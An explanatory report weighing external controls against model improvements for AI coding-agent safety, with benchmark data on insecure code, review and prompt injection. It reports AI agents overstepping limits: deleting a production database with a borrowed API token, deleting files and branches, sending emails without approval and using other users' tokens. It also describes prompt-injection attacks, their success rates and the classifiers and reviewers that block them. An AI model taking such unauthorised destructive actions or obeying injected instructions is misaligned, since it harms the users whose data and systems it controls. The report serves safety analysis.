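# Does safety in AI-assisted software development depend on external controls or on better models?

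## What can go wrong when AI writes and runs code, and what are the two ways to prevent it?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and uses tools to run commands, edit files, call online services and, where it has the credentials, change live systems. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. When a chatbot suggests a bad command, a person still has to run it, but a coding agent can run it itself. Its users therefore need some reason to believe that a bad command will do little damage. Some developers rely on external controls such as restricted access, approval, review and monitoring. Others expect the problem to shrink as models make fewer mistakes and follow instructions more closely.

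### How a coding agent works

The agent runs in a loop. The user's request goes into a prompt, the text the model works from, and the model generates a response, a step that OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* calls inference. The response is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. The agent's software carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, as *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works* describes. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an agent asked to fix a bug might read several files, run the tests, edit the code, run the tests again, correct a formatting error and run them once more.

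The software around the model is called the harness. According to ByteByteGo, the model does the reasoning, while the harness executes commands, collects outputs and manages permissions. The model itself only produces text. No file changes until the harness acts on that text, so it can be checked first.

An external control is a limit or check outside the model. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to restrict the files and network addresses a program can reach. Permissions limit what a credential can be used to do. With an approval prompt, a person decides whether to allow an action before the agent takes it, and with an action classifier, a separate model decides. Review and monitoring are also external controls, but written instructions to the agent are not, even when they are worded as prohibitions, because they work only if the model follows them.

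### Two hazards and four causes

OpenAI points out that an agent's output goes beyond the message the user reads, because tool calls change the environment, and that the main output is often code. This creates two risks. The agent may write code with a bug or security hole that nobody notices until people are using the software. It may also take a harmful action during the task, such as deleting or publishing something.

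The two hazards differ in the time between error and damage. Faulty code usually has to get past tests, a reviewer and a release before it hurts anyone, while a deletion takes effect at once unless somebody has built in a delay. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a product that makes this distinction. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because people can review them afterwards through version control, the system that records every change to the code. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier first. The hazards can overlap, as when an agent writes a faulty script for restructuring a database and runs it on live data in the same session. Still, evidence about one is weak evidence about the other, because a model whose code has fewer security holes may be just as likely to use a password it came across.

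For harmful actions, Anthropic lists four causes, with examples from an internal incident log.

- Overeagerness: the agent understands the goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. One user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent issued a delete command for branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones.
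- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges its blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has. It may take a shared resource for a test resource.
- Prompt injection: instructions planted in a file, web page or tool output turn the agent away from the user's task and towards an attacker's.
- A misaligned model: the model pursues a goal of its own.

The categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. When a user in the same log said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. This could be overeagerness or a mistake. Anthropic wrote that it evaluates every model for misalignment but did not currently see it in practice, though this is a developer's judgement of its own product. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience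 of 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. The count does not contradict Anthropic's statement, because an unrequested action may be overeagerness rather than misalignment.

Anthropic proposes blocking the action, whichever of the four causes is behind it. A control that makes a deletion impossible works even if nobody knows why the agent attempted it. But the four causes call for different improvements to the model.

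### What "a better model" can mean

People who say that better models will solve the problem may mean any of three properties. Capability is which tasks a model can do. Reliability is how seldom it fails at those tasks. Scope adherence is keeping to what the user has authorised, even when going further would help finish the task. For example, an agent removing an unused storage volume needs the capability to work out which systems depend on the volume, and the reliability to check this every time. If the removal requires a credential that nobody gave the agent for that purpose, scope adherence means that it stops and asks.

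Capability and reliability help mainly against honest mistakes. Scope adherence is the remedy for overeagerness, and resistance to prompt injection is similar, because both require the model to keep to what the user authorised. None of the three solves the problem of a misaligned model, which could be highly capable and appear obedient in tests.

These properties also do not have to improve together. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as more capable and more reliable than earlier versions, according to The American Bazaar. Yet in the company's own tests, the model sent emails without approval and used other users' authentication tokens, which a weaker model might never have found.

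### Expected harm

A simple product shows where each remedy does its work:

expected harm = N × p × m × D

N is the number of consequential actions the agent takes, p is the chance that one of them is harmful, m is the chance that no check stops a harmful action (the miss rate), and D is the size of the damage. The same product applies to faulty code if N is the number of changes that go into the software and m is the share of faults that tests and review miss.

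| Remedy | Factor it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| More capable model | p, through fewer mistakes; it may also raise N, as people hand it more work |
| More reliable model | p |
| Better scope adherence | p |
| Written instructions | p, and only as far as the model follows them |
| Tests, code review, approval prompts, action classifiers | m |
| Sandboxes and narrow permissions | m, down to zero for actions they make impossible; D for the rest |
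| Monitoring | m if the alarm comes in time, otherwise D |
| Undo periods and separate backups | D |

In a hypothetical team, AI agents perform 20,000 consequential actions a year, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The checks miss one in five harmful actions, and each miss costs $2,000. Of the 20 harmful actions expected each year, four would get through, for an expected loss of $8,000. Halving any one of these four figures would halve the loss, so a model that errs half as often would save the same $4,000 as checks that miss half as many harmful actions.

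Real damage is much less evenly distributed than that. If 19 of the 20 harmful actions cost $100 each and the last, deleting a live database, costs $1 million, the same miss rate gives an expected loss of $200,380, nearly all of it from the deletion. Halving p for every kind of action reduces the loss to $100,190, while a permission that puts the database out of the agent's reach reduces it to $380. A model that never attempted the deletion would do equally well, but the team can check in advance what a credential permits, whereas it can only estimate how a model will behave. Because damage is so uneven, using one average for each factor can also mislead. A check that catches the cheap errors and misses the expensive ones has a good miss rate but prevents very little harm. Calculating the product separately for each kind of action and adding the results is safer.

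### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live production database and the backups on the same storage volume. Most of the reporting relies on the account by the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an API token (a digital key that authorizes a program's requests) from a file unrelated to the task. The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the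 rental companies had no record of who they were.

Crane is an interested party. He had contacted lawyers by the time he posted, and he blames Cursor and Railway while saying little about his own part, for which commenters on Hacker News attacked him. But Railway, which has opposing interests, confirms the core of the story. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane is the only source for the credential mismatch and the agent's later explanation. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

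That explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. When he asked for its reasons, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding consequences. An account that a model writes afterward may not match what produced the action. If this one does, the case combines overeagerness, because the agent used a borrowed key for a deletion nobody had requested, with an honest mistake about what the volume held.

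Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has "all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery on Sunday 26 April according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, or on the Monday according to Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*. Railway's chief executive told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler that much of the earlier delay arose because a support engineer believed someone was already working on the ticket. Until the recovery, PocketOS ran on the old copy. The lasting harm was therefore about two days of disruption and manual work, rather than the loss of three months of records that the first reports described.

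A change in the model's behavior alone would have prevented the loss, if the agent had stopped at the mismatch, left the token alone or checked what the volume contained. Crane anticipates the reply that he should have used a better model, and says he was running the best one on sale. That is slightly inaccurate because, as Chandler notes, Opus 4.6 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship earlier that month. Nobody can tell from one event whether its successor would have stopped. The agent's failure to stay within the scope of its task is clearer here than any lack of capability.

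Better instructions might have helped. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive commands in git, the version control program, so it did not cover deleting a cloud volume. A broader rule would have, but the model could have ignored that too; system prompts, in Crane's words, are "advisory, not enforcing". He also says that Cursor's standing instructions and his own project's rules failed at once. Both safeguards were text for the same model to follow, so a single lapse could defeat both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

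PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and a token limited to that task could not have deleted the database. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that tokens for one workspace, project or environment existed and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account, though he concedes that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. The options he lists mostly limit where a token works, whereas Crane also wanted limits on which operations it can perform. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment could presumably still have deleted the live database.

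It is harder to judge whether a confirmation step at Railway would have prevented the deletion. Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Several commenters on Hacker News argued that an agent in this state would have answered "yes" to a request for confirmation. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one by text message. That would have worked if a person had read it carefully, but this is uncertain, since users of Claude Code accept 93% of approval prompts. Crane does not say in his post whether he had let Cursor run commands without asking. A delay depends less on anyone's attention, and Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface. The gap was known before the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted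 the wrong production volume through the same call, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. That customer describes the error as his own and does not mention an agent.

An off-site backup could not have stopped the deletion, but one eventually prevented most of the loss. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups", but PocketOS did not control them and did not know for two days that they would save its data. These backups also have limits. Another customer later asked for the same recovery after erasing data inside a database but leaving the volume in place. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that these were "two very different scenarios".

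The PocketOS case makes the external layers look decisive, partly because of how such cases become public. An agent that meets a credential mismatch and stops to ask goes unreported, so incidents show which controls were absent but don't measure how often models behave well. Such incidents keep occurring. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, though that case rests on a Reddit post. In March, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the teaching site DataTalks.Club, lost his production database to a Claude Code agent that was trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. His cloud provider restored the database within a day. Chandler observes that none of the precautions Grigorev then took involved the agent. He added backups in more places, daily tests that they restore, and protection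 against deletion. He wrote that he had removed the last safety layer himself by letting the agent run the final destructive commands.

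## Has AI-written code become safer as models improved, and what does review add?

PocketOS lost its database because of an action an AI agent took. The other hazard is faulty code that ships, which is easier to measure because researchers can give many models the same programming task and test the code each one writes. A widely reported series of these tests by the software security company Veracode shows almost no improvement in a year. Benchmarks that run agents on whole projects show some improvement, but even the best agents still write vulnerable code for most of the tasks.

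### Veracode's flat average

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test in which a model completes an unfinished function, guided by a comment saying what it should do. There are 80 of these tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four kinds of vulnerability. The vulnerabilities are SQL injection, where a database executes text submitted by an attacker; cross-site scripting, where another visitor's browser executes it; log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's records; and weak encryption. Each task has both a secure and an insecure solution, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode checks the completed code with its own scanner.

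The average pass rate was 55% in the first report and 56% in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models in the 2026 report, at 68%, while six scored between 50% and 53%. Since 2023, the share of code that is syntactically correct has risen from about half to nearly all. Veracode concludes that general progress in models does not by itself produce secure code.

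Veracode sells the scanner used to judge the code, and The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that the company has an obvious interest in alarming results. A bigger problem is that the average combines very different scores. Models passed 87% of the encryption tasks and 83% of those on SQL injection, but only 15% on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection. The average is near the middle mostly because half the tasks are easy and half are very hard. Models have little room to improve on the easy half. Their low scores on the hard half may come partly from the format, since a single function often does not show whether the program makes the text harmless elsewhere.

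A developer also uses one model, so the best score matters more than the mean, and it has not risen either. The Next Web notes that the previous year's leader reached 72%, against 68% for GPT-5.5. That is a difference of three or four tasks out of 80, too few to show a decline, but it gives no sign of progress. The headline average of 56% is also hard to reconcile with Veracode's breakdown, 51% for models built for coding and 52% for general-purpose ones, because no mix of the two groups can average 56%. The headline figure presumably describes a different set, perhaps the 11 newest models. Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, lists two more of these at 62%, and the published scores are consistent with a mean of about 56%.

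The series supports the narrower claim that a typical model, completing an isolated function unaided, makes these four kinds of error about as often as models did a year earlier. The tests include no reviewer and no agent that runs its own code, so they measure how often models produce flaws but not how often those flaws reach users.

### Benchmarks that run the code

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents *SusVibes*, a benchmark of 186 tasks built from open-source Python projects, in which an agent works inside a whole repository. Each task is based on a feature that a human programmer first wrote with a security flaw and later repaired. The researchers remove the feature and ask the agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether the old flaw is back. A solution counts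 as secure only if it passes both, because a program that does nothing would pass any security test.

SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the tasks, the highest share of any agent tested in 2025, and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. Endor Labs, another company that sells security products, has since run newer agents on the same benchmark. It reports the March 2026 results in *Is AI Coding Safe?* and the April results in *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record*. The last column below gives the share of working solutions that were also secure.

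| Source | Date | Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2025 | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Endor Labs | March 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Endor Labs | March 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Endor Labs | April 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.1% | 22.9% | 25% |
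| Endor Labs | April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 23.5% | 27% |

The best rate of secure solutions roughly doubled in about a year, mostly because agents completed more tasks. Among solutions that worked, the secure share rose only from 21% to 27%, and this is the figure that matters to someone who accepts code once it runs. Progress was also uneven. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS deletion, produced far more working solutions than Claude 4 Sonnet but fewer secure ones. Its successor almost tripled the secure rate in the same harness. Zhao and colleagues found a similar drop in security between two Gemini versions. On tasks that all the tested models solved, averaged over three harnesses, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

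Both the harness and the model affect these scores. GPT-5.5 completed 87.2% of the tasks in Cursor but 61.5% in Codex, and its security scores were 23.5% and 20.1%. Some scores also needed correcting because, according to *Recall, Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), agents had found leaked fixes in their workspace or remembered the published repair, and some of the scoring had been faulty. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* later raised the security score for GPT-5.4 in Codex from 17.3% to 21.8%, and put the leader, GPT-5.5 in Cursor, at 24.0%. Small differences between the rows above therefore mean little, but the wide gap between working and secure code remained after the re-scoring. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot* reports that a newer Claude model now leads on both measures.

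*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) also found improvement when it compared successive versions of open and closed models, both large and compact. In every family, the newest version wrote more code that was both plausible and secure than the first did, so "no progress" is wrong as a general statement about models. Where the large and compact models of a family differed significantly, the compact one was almost always less secure, though the difference shrank over time.

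Even recent models still produce secure code at a low rate. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability became three tasks: filling in the function that had contained it, writing the whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Each agent produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and was secure, 25.1%, and Kimi-K3 the lowest, 16.4%. Fable 5 avoided only 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three versions of the task. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tests and ranked in the middle of the six agents.

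The vulnerability rate of three-quarters in these results is much higher than the rate for ordinary AI-written code, because Wu and colleagues chose places where programmers had already made a security error and, among the public cases, preferred the hardest. The original human code fails every security test, since cases were selected on that basis. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* summarises a study in which scanners and manual inspection confirmed flaws in 48 of 2,315 snippets that ChatGPT had written for real developers, or about 2%. This figure is no better as a general estimate, because many snippets were fragments with little to attack and the scanners will have missed some flaws. The researchers also judged AI-written code about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code by developers. The benchmarks can be used to rank models and follow them over time, but they do not show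 that a person would have written safer code.

### What changes when someone asks for secure code

Wu and colleagues got all their main results without mentioning security in their requests. They then repeated the test for four models with one added sentence asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The secure rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3, and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. It barely changed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 18.0% to 19.1%. The share of working code rose or fell by at most about three percentage points.

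In 2025 such advice achieved much less. The *SusVibes* agents scored 11.8% even with a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness each task risked, the secure rate rose only to 15.1%, and working code fell slightly. When the model had to pick the likely weaknesses itself from a list, it reached 14.5%, but working code fell from 57% to 50%. The two benchmarks differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, three of the four newer models could evidently write a good deal of secure code that they did not write unasked, and tests without a reminder do not measure this improvement.

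In practice, a security instruction can help only if someone includes it in the prompt. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them do security-relevant programming tasks with an AI assistant. None put a security requirement in their first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant risk in the interview. This makes tests without a security instruction fairly realistic. It also suggests an easy remedy, since a company or toolmaker can add the instruction to every request, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result shows that not every model responds to it.

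The reminder helped least with weaknesses that depend on a policy. Without it, the six models in Wu and colleagues' test secured 34.3% of the tasks on memory safety, where the defence is usually a check next to the code being written. They secured 0.7% of the tasks on information exposure, where the program must withhold some data, and 2.4% of those on server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to contact an address it should refuse. Both categories still ranked near the bottom with the reminder. Which data a customer may see is a business decision that may not be recorded in the code. A more capable model could guess the policy more accurately or ask about it, but someone has to know what it is.

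### What tests, scanners and reviewers can find

Tests compare a program's results on chosen inputs with what somebody expected, so they are good at finding features that do not work but much weaker at finding misuse that nobody thought of. In one task, Kimi-K3 wrote a service that imports configuration files. It also wrote its own tests, and found and fixed an error in the handling of damaged files. The finished service passed all 33 of the model's checks and all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four hidden security tests because a file from an attacker could make the server run code. More checks of the same kind would not have helped because, as Wu and colleagues observe, the existing ones covered well-formed input and none covered hostile input.

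Static analysis tools, such as Veracode's scanner, check code for known dangerous patterns without running it. They can cover every line of every change, which no human reviewer can, but they only infer what a program does from its text. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, the scanners were easy to run but produced so many warnings that checking them by hand became the study's bottleneck. Checks of source text can also pass code they should fail. Wu and colleagues rewrote the security tests they had taken from an earlier collection because many of them inspected the source text, and an agent could sometimes pass by adding a particular comment. A scanner cannot detect a missing permission check if nothing in the code indicates that one is needed.

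AI reviewers have improved quickly. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* tested whether models could find and repair 56 confirmed flaws when given the files containing them. In October 2024, GPT-4o scored about 50% on both tasks. In September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found 46, 44 and 45 of the flaws and repaired 42, 44 and 43, or roughly 75–80%. This gain is larger than any in Veracode's series, and it suggests that recognising a flaw has become easier for models than avoiding it without being asked.

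That result covers only flaws that a scanner had already flagged, so it doesn't show how the models would do on flaws that scanners miss. The sample is small and contains only C, C++ and C#. The models also raised false alarms, in one case reporting several types of vulnerability in one harmless line that wrote a message to an error log. Frequent false alarms waste reviewers' time and may lead them to ignore the warnings.

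Human reviewers can use knowledge that isn't in the code, such as who should have access to a record or why a limit exists. In principle, this makes them most useful for finding the policy weaknesses that models and scanners handle worst. But they have to read the code closely enough to notice these weaknesses, and Bappy and colleagues found that engineers using AI assistants tend to shift their thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it. Reviewers then have to catch more problems while also reading more code.

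### Review when output doubles

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one company through this change. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review before they go in). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2. The researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to the use of AI itself, but this estimate is somewhat uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

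Because more people were also contributing, the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Because volume grew and a smaller share received comments, the number of pull requests without a human comment roughly quadrupled.

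The usual warning signs did not appear. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Developers were not noticeably more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. If the thinner review had let through a lot of code that visibly broke things, at least one of these figures should have worsened noticeably.

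A stable revert rate is much weaker evidence about security. Teams revert a change when they notice that it causes trouble, but the kind of code that fails only the benchmarks' security tests works normally until someone attacks it, so the flaw can remain for years. Teams may also fix a bug with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the usage level of April 2026, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones, and they say their measures miss defects, incidents and later maintenance costs.

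The number of problems can also grow while their rate stays stable or falls. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold even as the share of changes reverted fell. The same can happen with security flaws. With 3.1 times as many changes (N in the formula for expected harm), the share containing a flaw (p) would have to fall by about two-thirds to keep the number of flaws constant, assuming checks catch the same proportion as before. None of the unprompted benchmark results shows an improvement of that size.

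One company with unlimited AI budgets is a special case, and studies of public code on GitHub disagree about how far review has declined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human comments per thousand lines have fallen by roughly half since early 2024, for pull requests with and without traces of AI. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the share merged without review is near zero in the median project, for agents and humans alike. The results differ partly because the last study calculates a rate for each project first, so that a few very large projects do not dominate. A typical project can review everything while a large share of all changes goes unreviewed in other projects.

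Projects that skip reviews seem to choose which ones. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, projects merged 69% of the agents' changes to tests without review, but 25% of their bug fixes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although they merged faster. All of these studies count reviews and comments. The counts show how much attention reviewers give, but not how often they miss flaws, because a short comment can catch a serious flaw that a long discussion misses.

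### Can one model check another?

Because human reviewers have limited time, companies are letting models review model-written code. How much this adds depends on whether the reviewer misses the same errors as the author. Software engineers faced a similar question long before language models, with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong at the same time.

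John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every version had passed an acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But on 1,255 inputs, between two and eight versions failed together. This was far more than independent failures would produce, and the researchers rejected the assumption with high statistical confidence.

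A later analysis with Susan Brilliant found two reasons for these failures. Some of the programmers had made equivalent logical errors because certain parts of the problem were harder, and others had made different errors that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Working separately had not prevented this, since they all faced the same problem. The experiment shows that one cannot calculate the benefit of a second version by assuming that versions fail independently, though a second version may still be useful.

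Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same public code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study did not test code, but a similar calculation can be made for code from the results of Wu and colleagues. The table shows how many of the 450 tasks a given number of the six models solved securely, and how many would be expected if each model kept its own success rate but succeeded independently of the others.

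| Models that solved the task securely | Tasks observed | Tasks expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 107 |
| One | 62 | 174 |
| Two | 35 | 118 |
| Three | 22 | 42 |
| Four | 38 | 8 |
| Five | 22 | 1 |
| Six | 19 | 0 |

The models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 55% of the tasks that Claude Fable 5 had solved securely, but only 15% of those that Fable 5 had not. Together, the other five models solved a quarter of the tasks Fable 5 failed, whereas independent models with the same success rates would have solved about two-thirds. Wu and colleagues emphasize that at least one model solved 198 tasks, while the best single model solved only 113. They suggest that using a second model as a reviewer would catch more than any one model alone. That is probably right, but 198 is an upper limit because it assumes that somebody knows which of the six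 answers to pick.

One common cause of failure is memorized code. Security experts who audited 20 failed attempts per model found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability. A reviewing model that has memorized the same code may miss the vulnerability for the same reason. The specification is another common cause, as it was for Knight and Leveson's students. If it omits who may see a record, a reviewing model that reads only the specification and the code is missing the same information as the model that wrote the code.

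However, these figures come from models writing code, and reviewing is easier in one respect, because a reviewer can look for one attack that works instead of having to foresee every attack. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) tests FALCON, a system that takes this approach. Before the agent's change is final, FALCON attacks the changed parts of the program, verifies any violation it observes, and returns the successful attack to the agent so that it can fix the code. This repeats for up to five rounds. On the *SusVibes* tasks, FALCON raised the rate of secure solutions in every reported combination of model and harness, while the rate of working solutions stayed largely the same.

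In all those runs, the attacker and the verifier used the same model as the agent that wrote the code. By the reasoning about correlated errors, this should be the weakest possible arrangement, but it still helped, probably because a successful attack gives the model evidence it did not have while writing. The model then no longer has to judge whether the code looks safe. It still won't try attacks it never thinks of, so a different model, a scanner or a person who knows what the program must not reveal is more useful for finding those.

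## Do better models take fewer harmful actions?

More capable models do not reliably write safer code unless asked to. The record on harmful actions is better for prompt injection, which almost never works on some recent models. Progress is much less steady on the damage agents do on their own initiative. Twice in 2026, OpenAI built a more capable model that was more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

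### Changing the model or adding a check

In July 2026 an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested how easily attackers could hijack coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. It ran each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times. An attack counted as successful if, in real use, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

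| Agent and model | Added check | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models (average) | None | 0.09% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Action classifier | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.03% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated reviewer | 5.83% |

At 720 attempts per model, the two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 137 successful attacks without the reviewer and 42 with it, so the reviewer prevented about two-thirds of them. Replacing Sol with an unguarded Claude model would have prevented more than 99%. In the formula for expected harm, the reviewer lowered m from 1 to about 0.3, while changing models lowered p by a factor of about 200. A team worried about these particular attacks would have gained far more from changing models than from adding the reviewer.

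Anthropic's own classifier had almost nothing to stop, so this test could show little about how well it works. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

Anthropic paid for this test and published it while promoting a product, which is a reason for caution, although Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios hidden from Anthropic. The set-up may also have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser integration, a thin layer it had built over Chrome's functions, so the test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI's models did worse on the browser tasks than on the others. Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models ran at a lower setting, but how this affected the comparison is unknown. OpenAI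 had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the test.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. If anything, this should have made the attacks work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between the two companies. But an attacker targeting people who use Opus 5 could tune the attack on Opus 5 itself, and would probably succeed more often than the 0.09% measured here.

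A second benchmark, reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), shows a similar gap. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The rate for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any other developer, was 16.5%. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 20.8%, so upgrading to Sol, the newest version from the same developer, would have given a user almost no added protection.

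OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more favourable results from the company's own tests. Sol has a perfect score against known attacks that arrive through connectors, the links between a model and outside services. On a harder set, aimed at web search and function calls, it scores 0.910, compared with 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.423 for GPT-5.1. This is real progress on a fixed set of attacks. But a model with a perfect score on one set still followed planted instructions in almost a fifth of Trajectory Labs' attempts, so a high score is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks the developer has not collected.

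### Why repetition matters

A single-attempt success rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but attackers rarely have to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each attack has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 9.5%. A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan measures the effect of repeated attempts directly. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in this benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures.

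The attack success rates that Schneier reports grow in the same way, though a little more slowly than the formula predicts. Opus 5's rate rises from 0.2% on one attempt to 2.0% within 15, where independent attempts would give about 3%. Opus 4.8's rises from 0.5% to 5.5%, against a prediction of about 7%. This is probably because successes cluster in a few weak scenarios, while attacks on the rest fail however often they are repeated. Clustering keeps the overall success rate lower, but an attacker who finds a weak spot can return to it.

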